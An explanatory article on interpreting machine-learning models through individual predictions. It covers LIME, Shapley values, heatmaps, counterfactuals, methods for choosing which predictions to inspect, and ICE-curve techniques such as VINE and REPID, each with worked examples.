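# Understanding a Machine-Learning Model by Visualising Its Individual Predictions

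## Local and global explanations of a model

A machine-learning model is a rule that turns inputs into outputs. A computer fits the rule to examples instead of a programmer writing it. For example, a bank's model may turn a loan applicant's record into a decision to lend or refuse, and an image classifier turns a photograph into a label such as "ship". A single input, such as a record, a photograph or a passage of text, is called an *instance*. Its *features* are the separate items that make it up, such as the income and savings in a loan record or the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The output is called the model's *prediction*, even when it is not about the future.

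Modern models can contain millions of fitted numbers, and a person learns very little about what a model does by reading them. Researchers have therefore looked for explanations on two scales. A *local explanation* explains why the model gave its output for one instance, such as an applicant or a photograph. A *global explanation* explains how the model behaves over a population of inputs. Authors agree on what "local" means, but less on what "global" means. In *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Du, Liu and Hu (2018) reserve "global" for understanding gained by inspecting a model's structure and parameters. In the chapter *Methods Overview* of his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar applies it to methods that describe how features affect predictions on average across a dataset. Someone who can only give a model inputs and read its outputs may be able to get a global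 explanation in Molnar's sense, but not in Du, Liu and Hu's.

Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021) point out in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* that a person can work up from local to global explanations, starting with single instances, then moving to groups of instances, and then to the whole model. Visualising a model through its individual predictions follows this approach by explaining many predictions, drawing the explanations, and combining them to describe the model as a whole.

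### When one list of weights is enough

Some models hardly need the detour. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots$$

In a linear model, if the weight on income is 0.2, an extra unit of income raises the score by 0.2 for every applicant. The list of weights therefore explains both each prediction and the whole model. However, Du and colleagues warn that weights can mislead when the features come in different units, because income in pounds gets a far smaller weight than the same income in thousands of pounds. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, adds that a weight depends on which other features the model includes. The association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or weak immunity. A list of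 several hundred weights is also too long for anyone to take in.

A nonlinear model has no such list. For example, a lender's model might approve a loan (output 1) only if the applicant has both a high income and savings, and otherwise refuse it (output 0). Income would then decide the outcome for applicants with savings but make no difference for those without. No pair of fixed weights reproduces this behaviour, because refusing the applicants who have only one of the two would require both weights to be zero, and then nobody would get a loan.

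*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) quantifies this difficulty by measuring a feature's relevance to a prediction as the probability that the model gives the same answer for another random instance with the same value of that feature. In the toy example, "no savings" has a relevance of 1 for a refused applicant, because the model refuses everyone without savings. "Has savings" has a relevance of only one half for an approved applicant, if half the population has a high income. The paper also uses a loan example to argue that, when features interact, income may be enough to explain one applicant's result but explain little across all applicants.

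Real models can use different features for different inputs. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, illustrate this with two classifiers that separate one species of iris from two others. The linear classifier uses sepal width for every flower, while the nonlinear one uses a combination of sepal width and sepal length that varies from flower to flower. They also examine a deep neural network, a model made of many layers of simple computing units, that recognises ships. In some photographs the wheelhouse contributes most to the label "ship", and in others the sails or the bow do. When Lapuschkin and colleagues average these contributions over all the ship photographs, the centre of the image stands out. This average is correct, but it doesn't explain how the network recognises a sailing boat.

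### Four kinds of local explanation

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", replaces the model with a linear one in the neighbourhood of a single instance. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, begin by describing the instance in terms a person can follow: the words present in a text, or patches of similar pixels in an image. LIME then makes a few thousand altered copies, each with a random selection of words deleted or patches greyed out, and runs the model on every copy. Finally it fits a linear model $g$ to those outputs by minimising

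$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $f$ is the original model, $z$ is an altered copy of the instance, and $z'$ records which words or patches the copy retains. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the copy gets further from the original, so that near copies count for more, and $\Omega$ caps the number of words or patches in the explanation. The weights of $g$ are the explanation. For a patient whom a model diagnoses with flu, they might show that sneezing and headache counted towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counted against it. Ribeiro and colleagues note that deleting patches cannot explain a model that calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro", and that no linear fit will be faithful where the model is highly non-linear even close to the instance. A good fit near one instance also does not guarantee a good fit elsewhere, because a feature can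 matter a great deal to the model overall and not at all to a particular prediction.

*Shapley values* come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them as the basis of SHAP, their method and software for dividing a prediction among the features. Write $v(S)$ for the model's average output when one knows only the features in the set $S$ and leaves the rest open. With $F$ the set of all features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

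$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in the average output when one learns the value of feature $i$ after those in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. So the formula gives the average change from learning feature $i$ when the features are revealed one at a time, in every possible order.

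Suppose half of the toy lender's applicants have a high income and half have savings, independently of each other. Before either feature is known, the model's average output is 0.25, because it approves only the quarter of applicants who have both. Consider an applicant with a high income and no savings, whom the model refuses. If income comes first, it raises the average from 0.25 to 0.5, a change of +0.25, and the lack of savings then lowers it to 0, a change of −0.5. If savings come first, their absence lowers the average from 0.25 to 0, a change of −0.25, and learning the income changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives +0.125 for income and −0.375 for savings. These add up to −0.25, the difference between this applicant's output of 0 and the starting average. Lundberg and Lee call this property *local accuracy*. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive attribution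 that has it together with two other properties: a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's value never falls when a change to the model makes that feature contribute more. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so in practice the software approximates the values.

For images, the usual display is a *heatmap*, which colours each pixel by its contribution to the prediction. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, compute these contributions by working backwards through the network. They divide the output score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each supplied, and repeat this layer by layer down to the pixels. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs supplied 2 and 1, the inputs receive 4 and 2. The pixel scores therefore add up to the output,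 with positive scores as evidence for the label and negative scores as evidence against it. This property is a weak guarantee, because Bach and colleagues give a rule that satisfies it but assigns every pixel the same sign as the prediction, so no pixel can count as evidence against the prediction. Lapuschkin and colleagues also distinguish this method from older *sensitivity* maps, which show where a small change to a pixel would alter the score most, rather than what produced the score. With either kind of map, the viewer has to recognise that the highlighted pixels show a sail, for example, because, as *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) observes, a map of influential pixels carries no information about what they depict.

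LIME, Shapley values and relevance heatmaps all give each feature a number, and for that reason they go by the common name of *feature attributions*. The remaining kind of explanation gives a change instead: the smallest alteration to the instance that would flip the prediction. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, have in mind a refused applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. They find such a *counterfactual* $x'$ for an instance $x$ and a desired output $y'$ by solving

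$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x'),$$

which pushes the output towards $y'$ while keeping the distance $d$ from the original small. A great deal hangs on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades and asked what would bring each student to the average. With plain squared distance, the answer for one student was to raise an earlier grade-point average from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. Once they rescaled each feature by its spread, the answer became a grade-point average of 2.9 and a much better entrance exam.

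For data in which every feature is either present or absent, Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues (2017) adapted a procedure by Martens and Provost in *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations*. The procedure removes features from an instance one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal changes the score most, until the predicted label changes. The removed features are the explanation.

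Applied to the toy lender, the two families of explanation give different kinds of answer:

| Applicant | Output | Shapley value of income | Shapley value of savings | Smallest change that flips the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, savings | 1 | +0.375 | +0.375 | Lose either one |
| High income, no savings | 0 | +0.125 | −0.375 | Acquire savings |
| Low income, savings | 0 | −0.375 | +0.125 | Raise income |
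| Low income, no savings | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 | Both |

The same high income contributes +0.375 for one applicant and +0.125 for another because the model is nonlinear. In the last column, the smallest change for the applicant with a high income and no savings leaves income alone, but income still mattered, since savings would not have helped without it. Wachter and colleagues likewise point out that a counterfactual that alters a person's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show that race had no effect.

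### Three things that understanding the whole model can mean

Collecting local explanations is supposed to lead to global understanding, and people use that phrase for at least three different achievements.

One sense of understanding a model is being able to predict what it will do with an input one has not yet tried. Lipton describes a strict version, in which a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Deep networks fail that test, but so do large linear models and deep decision trees, and Lipton thinks a compact neural network could do better than either. Later authors don't require the person to do the calculations. They ask only whether explanations help someone predict the outputs, a property they call *simulatability*. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, in which a person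 predicts the output for a given input, from counterfactual simulation, in which a person has seen an output and predicts how it will change if the input changes. The counterfactual version looks closer to what most people would call understanding, since it tests whether the person knows how the output depends on particular features.

However, a forecaster can score well with little information about the model. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had large language models stand in for people and forecast the outputs of text classifiers. They balanced the test so that the classifier was wrong half the time, so a forecaster who always gave the correct label would score 0.5. The language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets when they knew only the task and the names of the classes, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour.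 Adding explanations then helped little. To reach 0.7, a forecaster must match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, and the language models presumably did so because the same texts mislead both. The experiment gives no direct evidence about human readers, but it shows that a high forecasting score need not reflect knowledge of the model. *Faithfulness*, meaning how well an explanation reflects what the model uses, therefore needs a separate test. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) likewise treats simulatability as a measure of how useful an explanation is.

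Another achievement is an inventory of the model's *decision strategies*, the recurring ways in which it reaches a prediction. For the ship classifier, the inventory would include wheelhouses, sails and bows. Krause and colleagues encountered the need for such an inventory during a year of work with experts at the NYU Langone Medical Center, on models that predict whether the hospital will admit an emergency patient from the drugs the patient receives. The experts wanted to know which small sets of drugs accounted for most of the predictions, and whether the model used different sets for different groups of patients. Such an inventory does not necessarily let anyone forecast the model's outputs. Someone who knows that the network uses sails to recognise some ships may still be unable to predict how it will classify a photograph with a sail in one corner and a lighthouse in the middle.

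People may also want to find where the model fails, or will fail once it is in use. Lipton argues that anyone deciding whether to hand over control to a model should care about which examples it gets right, not only how many. Lipton retells a case from Caruana and colleagues in which a model gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have withdrawn the treatment that kept their risk low. An explanation that lists asthma as a reason for low risk would make a doctor suspicious.

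The case for local explanations is most open to dispute when they are used to find a model's failures. Ribeiro and colleagues think that looking at a few well-chosen explained predictions will expose problems that validation scores miss. Wachter and colleagues doubt that explanations of single decisions are the right tool for finding systematic bias, and expect large-scale statistical analysis to do better. Their doubt is reasonable, because one unfair refusal shows that the model can treat someone unfairly but not how often it does. Aggregation is in effect an attempt to combine the two approaches by running statistics on the explanations themselves.

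### From single instances to a global picture

Understanding a model through its individual predictions takes five steps: select, explain, display, aggregate and check. Practitioners often reorder or repeat the middle ones.

Selecting means deciding which instances to explain. Ribeiro and colleagues pick a handful of representative ones because a person has time for only a few. Krause and colleagues explain every instance in their test data and let the user select among them by filtering on screen. A handful can miss a strategy the model rarely uses, but a complete set can take hours to compute and is more than anyone will read without help.

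Explaining means computing a local explanation for each selected instance, and the choice of method limits how the explanations can be analysed later. Attributions are numbers, so one can average, plot or cluster them. Minimal changes are sets of features, so it is natural to count how many instances share the same set. Later steps also cannot correct an attribution that misstates what the model used.

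Display makes an explanation visible, as a bar for each word, colours over the pixels or a point on a chart. Aggregation combines many explanations into one display, score, group or rule, and always loses some information, as when the average ship heatmap lost the sails. A single summary figure can also lose its meaning. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* gives the example of a score of 15 for the importance of one kind of image segment across a dataset, which means nothing to a reader without other scores for comparison.

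The analyst can check an explanation against the model and the data. If a visualisation suggests that a classifier relies on some detail, the analyst can remove that detail from an image, or paste it into another, and see whether the prediction changes. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with a source tag that a classifier had come to associate with horses. Krause and colleagues' interface groups all the patients whose predictions share an explanation, counts how many of those predictions were right, and opens the individual records. A doctor can then compare patients for whom the same few drugs led to a correct prediction with patients for whom they led to a wrong one.

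## Choosing which predictions to inspect

A person inspecting a model for an afternoon will read perhaps ten to fifty explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues call this number the reader's *budget*, $B$. The choice of instances matters because a reader can only notice behaviour that occurs in the instances they inspect.

### Random sampling

The simplest rule is to draw instances at random. Suppose a model relies on a watermark in a share $p$ of all inputs. One draw misses this behaviour with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent draws all miss it with probability

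$$(1-p)^n.$$

If a behaviour affects 1% of inputs, 50 random draws will miss it about 60% of the time, since $0.99^{50}\approx 0.605$. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 299 draws, or 2,995 if it affects one input in a thousand.

Even these numbers are optimistic, because they apply only if the reader recognises the behaviour at first sight. A single heatmap with a bright corner may look like noise, and the reader may need a second one to suspect a watermark. The reader needs 473 draws for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least twice if it occurs in 1% of predictions.

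Unlike more selective rules, random sampling lets proportions in the sample estimate proportions in the dataset. If ten of 50 explanations rely on the background, then roughly a fifth of all predictions probably do. If a behaviour affected 6% of inputs, 50 draws would reveal it more than 95% of the time, so not finding it suggests that it is rarer than that.

### Submodular pick

People can inspect only a limited number of predictions, and a random sample often includes near-duplicates. Ribeiro and colleagues designed *submodular pick* to avoid this by choosing instances whose explanations together include as many important features as possible.

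The method starts by explaining every candidate instance and putting the results in a matrix $W$, with a row for each instance and a column for each feature. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the absolute value of feature $j$'s weight in the explanation of instance $i$. Each feature then gets an importance

$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}},$$

so a feature scores highly if it has large weights or appears in many explanations. The *coverage* of a set $V$ of instances is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of their explanations:

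$$c(V)=\sum_j \mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{some } i\in V \text{ has } W_{ij}>0\bigr]\; I_j .$$

Finding the set of $B$ instances with the highest coverage is NP-hard, so no known fast method works in every case. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore build the set greedily, adding the instance that raises coverage most at each step.

Here is an invented example with four loan applicants and four features:

| | Income | Savings | Debt | Postcode |
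|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Applicant B | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Applicant C | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Applicant D | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Column total | 9 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Importance $I_j$ | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the budget is two predictions. On its own, A covers income and savings and scores 5. B and C each score 6, and D scores 4. The greedy search breaks the tie by taking B. C now adds nothing, because B already covers income and debt. A adds 2 for savings and D adds 1 for postcode, so the search takes A and finishes with a score of 8. The best pair is A and D, which covers all four features and scores 9, but the greedy search does not undo its choice of B.

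Coverage is *submodular*, meaning that an instance never adds more to a large set than it would to a smaller set inside it. The greedy search therefore always achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *ExplainReduce*, give the sharper bound $1-((k-1)/k)^k$ for $k$ picks, which is 75% for two. In the loan example, the greedy search reached 89%. These guarantees apply to the coverage score, and a high score is useful only if it measures something the reader needs to know.

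The method can miss important features. In the example, it left out postcode, which is probably the feature a bank's auditor would most want to see, because postcode appeared only once and with a small weight. Using absolute values also discards the direction of each effect. If income counted against B and in favour of C, the method would still treat C as redundant. The method also depends on short explanations. In the earlier toy lender example, every applicant has a nonzero Shapley value for both income and savings, so any single applicant achieves full coverage and the method cannot rank the candidates for a second pick. *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (Li, Cummings and Mintz, 2020) also reports an argument by van der Linden and colleagues that submodular pick has limits as a guide to global behaviour and that the formula for combining local weights matters.

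Computing time can be an obstacle too, since the method has to explain all the candidates before choosing among them. In 2016, LIME took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network, so 500 candidates would have taken about three and a half days.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method with a simulated user who had to choose between two classifiers of book or DVD reviews. They added ten artificial features to the data. Each appeared in 20% of one class and 10% of the other in the training and validation reviews, so it looked informative, but in 10% of each class in the test reviews. They trained pairs of random forests, models that combine many decision trees, until the two had nearly the same accuracy on the validation reviews but differed in accuracy by at least 5% on the test reviews. The simulated user looked at $B$ explanations, distrusted any artificial feature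 that appeared in them, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on distrusted features.

Over 800 runs, the simulated user identified the better forest more often with LIME and submodular pick than with any other combination. When the user saw only a few explanations, this combination did much better than LIME with random picks. However, the test suits the method unusually well, because the user recognises an artificial feature immediately and needs to see it only once, and coverage rewards showing each feature once. The test provides little evidence about problems in how features combine.

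In *Optimal Piecewise Local-Linear Approximations* (2018), submodular pick did slightly better than random choice on one measure of variety and worse on another. The paper used each method to select four instances, then measured the average distance from each to its nearest neighbour in the selection. For the explanations, submodular pick scored 0.63 and random choice 0.60. For the instances' feature values, submodular pick scored 3.20 and random choice 3.75. The paper was promoting a rival method, which beat both, but the results suggest that covering many features does not guarantee a varied set of cases.

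Coverage can also count instances instead of features. Seppäläinen and colleagues treat each local explanation as a small predictive model that covers every instance for which it reproduces the original model's prediction within a set error. Unlike a count of features, this measure can distinguish two explanations that use the same features in opposite directions. On several datasets, five explanations chosen by such criteria matched the model's outputs about as closely as a full set of 500, and more closely than five random ones. On a census dataset, the method equalled or beat submodular pick. But a strategy that the model uses for 1% of inputs can contribute only 1% to a score that counts instances, so a small selection will usually leave it out.

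### Sampling by outcome

When the true answers are available, a reader can sort predictions by whether they were right. For a model that answers yes or no, the four groups are true positives and true negatives, which are correct, and false positives and false negatives, which are wrong. The reader then picks a few instances from each group.

Suppose a model screens 10,000 patients for a disease and produces 80 true positives, 20 false negatives, 495 false positives and 9,405 true negatives. A random sample of 20 patients would contain no false negatives 96% of the time, even though a missed disease may be the most serious mistake the model makes. Drawing five patients from each of the four groups guarantees that the sample includes five false negatives. However, the sample no longer reflects the proportions in the data, since each false negative represents four patients and each true negative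 represents 1,881. Half of the sampled predictions are wrong, so a reader who forgets how the sample was drawn will overestimate the model's error rate.

Comparing the groups can be revealing. When Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to judge a classifier of huskies and wolves, they showed them eight correct predictions and two mistakes. But sorting by outcome doesn't single out Clever Hans behaviour, in which the model gets the right answer from an accidental cue. If eight of the 80 true positives in the screening example depended on a hospital's stamp on the scan, a random sample of five true positives would include none of those eight nearly 60% of the time.

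The method also relies on the labels being right. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) took the images that the network ResNet-101 had misclassified in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and asked five people whether the network's label was relevant to each one. All five said yes for 39.76% of these supposed errors. Often the photograph showed more than one thing, and ImageNet's label named only one of them. "Relevant" is a lenient standard, but someone who inspected ten of these errors to find flaws in the network could expect about four to be labelling problems instead.

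### Typical and atypical examples

Some genuine errors occur because the instance is atypical. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) reports that models do worse on atypical pictures of an object, and gives the example of a whistle that a model labelled "perfume". The paper adds that judging which pictures are atypical is hard and largely subjective.

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, replace that judgement with a calculation. Their method, MMD-critic, selects *prototypes*, which are instances typical of the data, and *criticisms*, which are instances that the prototypes represent badly. It needs a kernel $k(x,x')$, a function that measures how similar two instances are. For $n$ instances $x_i$ and $m$ prototypes $z_j$, the method looks for prototypes that minimise the squared *maximum mean discrepancy*:

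$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j)-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,z_j)+\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}k(z_i,z_j).$$

The middle term rewards prototypes that resemble many instances, and the last penalises prototypes that resemble each other. The method adds prototypes greedily. It then looks for instances where the *witness function*

$$f(x)=\frac1n\sum_i k(x,x_i)-\frac1m\sum_j k(x,z_j)$$

is far from zero. A positive value means that the prototypes under-represent the data around $x$, and a negative value means that they over-represent it. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides on the paper that share its title, shows that a further term favours criticisms that differ from one another.

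Suppose that, of ten photographs, six show container ships, three show sailing boats and one shows a submarine, and that the similarity between two photographs is 1 if they show the same kind of vessel and 0 otherwise. If three prototypes are allowed, the greedy search selects two container ships and a sailing boat. The witness function is then $6/10-2/3\approx-0.07$ for container ships, $3/10-1/3\approx-0.03$ for sailing boats, and $1/10-0=0.1$ for the submarine, which becomes the criticism. If submarines made up only 1% of a larger collection, their value would be 0.01, and a common kind of vessel could outrank them if its share of the prototypes differed slightly from its share of the photographs. Criticisms are therefore better at showing groups underrepresented among the prototypes than at finding very rare cases.

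The evidence that criticisms help people is weak. In Kim and colleagues' pilot study, as Jitkrittum's slides show, four participants assigned each new image to one of six groups. They were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with a random selection and 56% with all the images. Stock and Cisse ran a similar task and collected 1,600 valid answers. People scored 53.18% with MMD-critic's prototypes alone, 50.64% with criticisms added and 49.80% with random images. Criticisms lowered the score for two of the three selection methods, although Stock and Cisse write that criticisms always help. The differences were also small relative to the reported spread of about three points.

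A more basic limitation is that MMD-critic summarises only what the kernel compares. If the kernel compares raw pixels, the prototypes summarise the photographs and reveal nothing about the model until someone looks at its predictions for them. Stock and Cisse used the model to select the images. They altered each image in small steps designed to make the network change its prediction. They chose as prototypes the images that the network still classified correctly after ten steps, and as criticisms those it misclassified after one.

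Stock and Cisse used this method to find a racial bias in the class "basketball". Black people appeared in 53% of the training images and white people in 55%. Among the prototypes they inspected, about 78% showed a black person and 44% a white person, while among the criticisms the figures were about 20% and 90%. They then collected pairs of similar photographs from the internet in which skin colour was the main visible difference. The network labelled every picture with a black person "basketball" and gave the matching pictures other labels. This was much more direct evidence of the bias than the prototypes had given.

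Prototypes can also come from the explanations. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) describes each image by the concepts that contributed to its prediction and then looks for typical combinations. Among eight prototypes for the class "bucket", one had heavy contributions from "cat" concepts, and the example images for another carried a Chinese watermark. Such prototypes are closer to what the reader wants, since two photographs that look alike may get the same label for different reasons. A short list of prototypes still does not show how common each combination is. *ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) partly addresses this by weighting each prototype by its importance in representing the data.

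### Behaviour outside the dataset

All these rules choose from instances already collected. If a behaviour appears only on other inputs, its share $p$ in the dataset is zero, and the reader is certain to miss it however many instances they draw. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) notes that submodular pick needs a sample that represents the entire data space. Li and colleagues point out that coverage of all possible inputs may be impossible to compute when nobody knows those inputs in advance.

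Predictions within a dataset can sometimes reveal why a model fails on data from elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from those about Christianity. It was right on 94.0% of held-out posts but on only 57.3% of web pages about the same subjects. One reason was the word "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, almost all of them in the atheism class. A random sample of ten posts would have a 92% chance of including at least one with that word, and an explanation that highlighted it would warn the reader before the classifier was used on web pages.

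Other failures come without such a warning. Stock and Cisse found that their network often labelled pictures of street lamps against a blue sky "traffic light", and they illustrated this with images from the internet. If a dataset has no such photographs, a reader could study every explanation in it and never discover the mistake. The remedy is to add new examples before choosing which to inspect, preferably from the setting where the model will be used. A bank, for instance, could choose from this month's loan applications as well as the old records it used to train the model.

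## Drawing one response curve for each instance

An analyst can plot a response curve for one instance by varying a single feature, holding the others fixed, and recording the model's output at each value. The curve shows what the model would have predicted if that feature had been higher or lower, which a feature attribution doesn't show. For a refused loan applicant, it might show the model's score at every income from £10,000 to £100,000. The income at which the curve crosses the bank's threshold gives a counterfactual that changes only income.

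Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, named this an *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curve and proposed drawing one for every instance on the same chart. For instance $i$ and feature $j$, the curve is

$$f_j^{(i)}(v)=f\bigl(v,\;x_{-j}^{(i)}\bigr),$$

where $v$ is the trial value of feature $j$ and $x_{-j}^{(i)}$ contains the instance's own values for all the other features. The older *partial dependence plot*, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, is the average of these curves over all $n$ instances:

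$$\mathrm{PD}_j(v)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_j^{(i)}(v).$$

Suppose a model predicts four patients' chances of recovery at different doses of a drug:

| Patient | Low dose | Medium dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The partial dependence plot is a flat line at 0.5. Seen alone, it would suggest that the dose makes no difference, although the dose changes every patient's prediction by 0.6. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) keeps opposite effects from cancelling out by measuring how much each curve varies, then averaging those measurements. The resulting score would show that the dose matters, but not that it helps two patients and harms the other two.

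Goldstein and colleagues found a similar pattern in data from a clinical trial of depression treatments. They modelled the symptoms of 156 people after 15 weeks of either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The average line was flat, so the two treatments looked equivalent. But switching an individual from therapy to the drug changed their predicted score by between −3 and +3 points, a clinically significant range. The model generally predicted that married people would do better with therapy and unmarried people with the drug.

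A pattern like this may be a quirk of the fitted model, so Goldstein and colleagues devised a visual test. They generated 19 artificial datasets in which the treatment had the same effect on everyone, refitted the model to each, and mixed the real plot with the 19 resulting plots. If the treatment effect were uniform, a viewer would have a one in 20 chance of picking out the real plot. The depression plot was easy to identify. A plot of wine quality against acidity was much harder to pick out, so the evidence for an interaction there was weaker.

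### Centred and derivative curves

If a feature has the same effect whatever the values of the others, its ICE curves are parallel, with the same shape but possibly different heights. Curves with different shapes show that the feature interacts with at least one other feature.

Shapes are hard to compare when the curves start at very different heights. A *centred* ICE plot subtracts each curve's value at a reference point $v^*$, usually the lowest or highest value of the feature:

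$$f_j^{(i)}(v)-f_j^{(i)}(v^*).$$

With the low dose as the reference, the curves for patients A and B run from 0 to +0.6, and those for C and D run from 0 to −0.6. A sicker patient whose chances rose from 0.1 to 0.7 would have the same centred curve as A.

A *derivative* ICE plot shows the slope of each curve instead of its height. If the feature doesn't interact with others, all the slopes at a given value are equal, so the places where they spread out show where an interaction occurs. Goldstein and colleagues used one to examine a model of house prices in Boston neighbourhoods. The slopes for home age were all close to zero up to an age of about 60. Beyond that, greater age raised the predicted price in some neighbourhoods and lowered it in others. Colouring the curves by number of rooms showed that greater age tended to raise the predicted price where homes had many rooms and lower it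 where they had few.

Colouring works only if the analyst thinks of the right second feature. With thousands of instances, the curves also cover one another.

### VINE

Britton (2019), in *VINE*, tried to solve both problems by automatically grouping the curves and describing each group. VINE first clusters the curves for a feature by their slopes, because clustering by height produced groups that looked wrong to a person. It then describes each cluster with a rule, which is the yes-or-no question about one feature that best separates the cluster's members from all other instances, such as "is it a working day?". Finally, it merges clusters whose rules use the same feature in the same direction, with thresholds no more than 5% of the feature's range apart. VINE draws each cluster's average curve over the partial dependence plot.

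For a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the partial dependence plot for the hour of the day peaked at the morning and evening rush hours. VINE found a separate curve for weekends and holidays, in which rentals rose more gently and without the commuter peaks. It found this difference without the analyst having to suspect beforehand that working days mattered.

Britton evaluated VINE on models of diabetes severity, Boston house prices and bicycle rentals. One test compared its rules with the H-statistic, an established measure of how strongly two features interact. The feature in VINE's rule was among the three strongest interactors in 60.5%, 64.2% and 65.7% of cases respectively, compared with 30%, 23.1% and 27.3% by chance. This agreement is limited evidence because the H-statistic can rank interactions wrongly. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022) showed in *REPID* that this happens because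 the statistic also depends on how strongly each feature acts alone.

Britton's other main test, the *Information Ceiling*, measured how well a perfectly careful reader could reproduce the model's predictions from the plots. For each feature, a program looked up the instance's value on the appropriate curve. It then added the results to the average prediction and compared the total with the model's output. VINE did better than partial dependence on all three datasets and better than the instances' own ICE curves on two. Because no people took part, the test gives only an upper limit on what readers could learn this way.

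Averaged curves can beat an instance's own on this test, even though the instance's own curves pass through its exact prediction. Britton suggests that averaging smooths out instabilities, but adding ICE curves together also counts interactions more than once. For example, the toy lender approves only applicants with both high income and high savings. If an approved applicant's two curves each run from 0 to 1 and are centred on their means, income and savings contribute +0.5 each. Adding these to the average output of 0.25 gives 1.25 instead of 1. The partial dependence curves contribute +0.25 each and give 0.75, which is equally far off. ICE can therefore score poorly even when the individual curves are correct.

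### Splitting the data until the curves agree

VINE forms its clusters first and looks for rules afterwards, so a rule may describe its cluster badly or overlap with another rule. The user also has to choose the initial number of clusters. In a simulation by Herbinger and colleagues, VINE reduced five clusters to three, but two of the three still contained curves with clearly different shapes.

Their own method, REPID, considers only groups that a rule can define. It tries every way of splitting the instances in two on another feature, such as "aged 50 or under", and chooses the split that minimises

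$$\sum_{g}\sum_{i\in g}\sum_{k}\bigl(c_i(v_k)-\bar c_g(v_k)\bigr)^2.$$

Here $c_i$ is the curve of instance $i$ after subtracting its own mean, $\bar c_g$ is the average of these curves in group $g$, and the $v_k$ are the trial values. REPID then splits each group again in the same way until the improvement is too small.

Before any split, each of the four patients' curves is 0.3 away from the average at the low and high doses and matches it at the medium dose, so the sum of squared distances is $4\times2\times0.3^2=0.72$. If A and B are under 50 and C and D are over 50, splitting at age 50 reduces the sum to zero. A split that put one rising and one falling curve in each group would leave it at 0.72.

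In a simulation with known interactions, REPID removed 97.5% of this variation and split only on the features that interacted. On Titanic passenger data, it removed 64% of the variation in the curves for age, mostly by splitting on sex, class and fare. For male passengers in the middle and lower classes, predicted survival fell sharply from infancy to age 20–30. For female passengers who were in the upper or middle class or had paid a high fare, it stayed high at every age.

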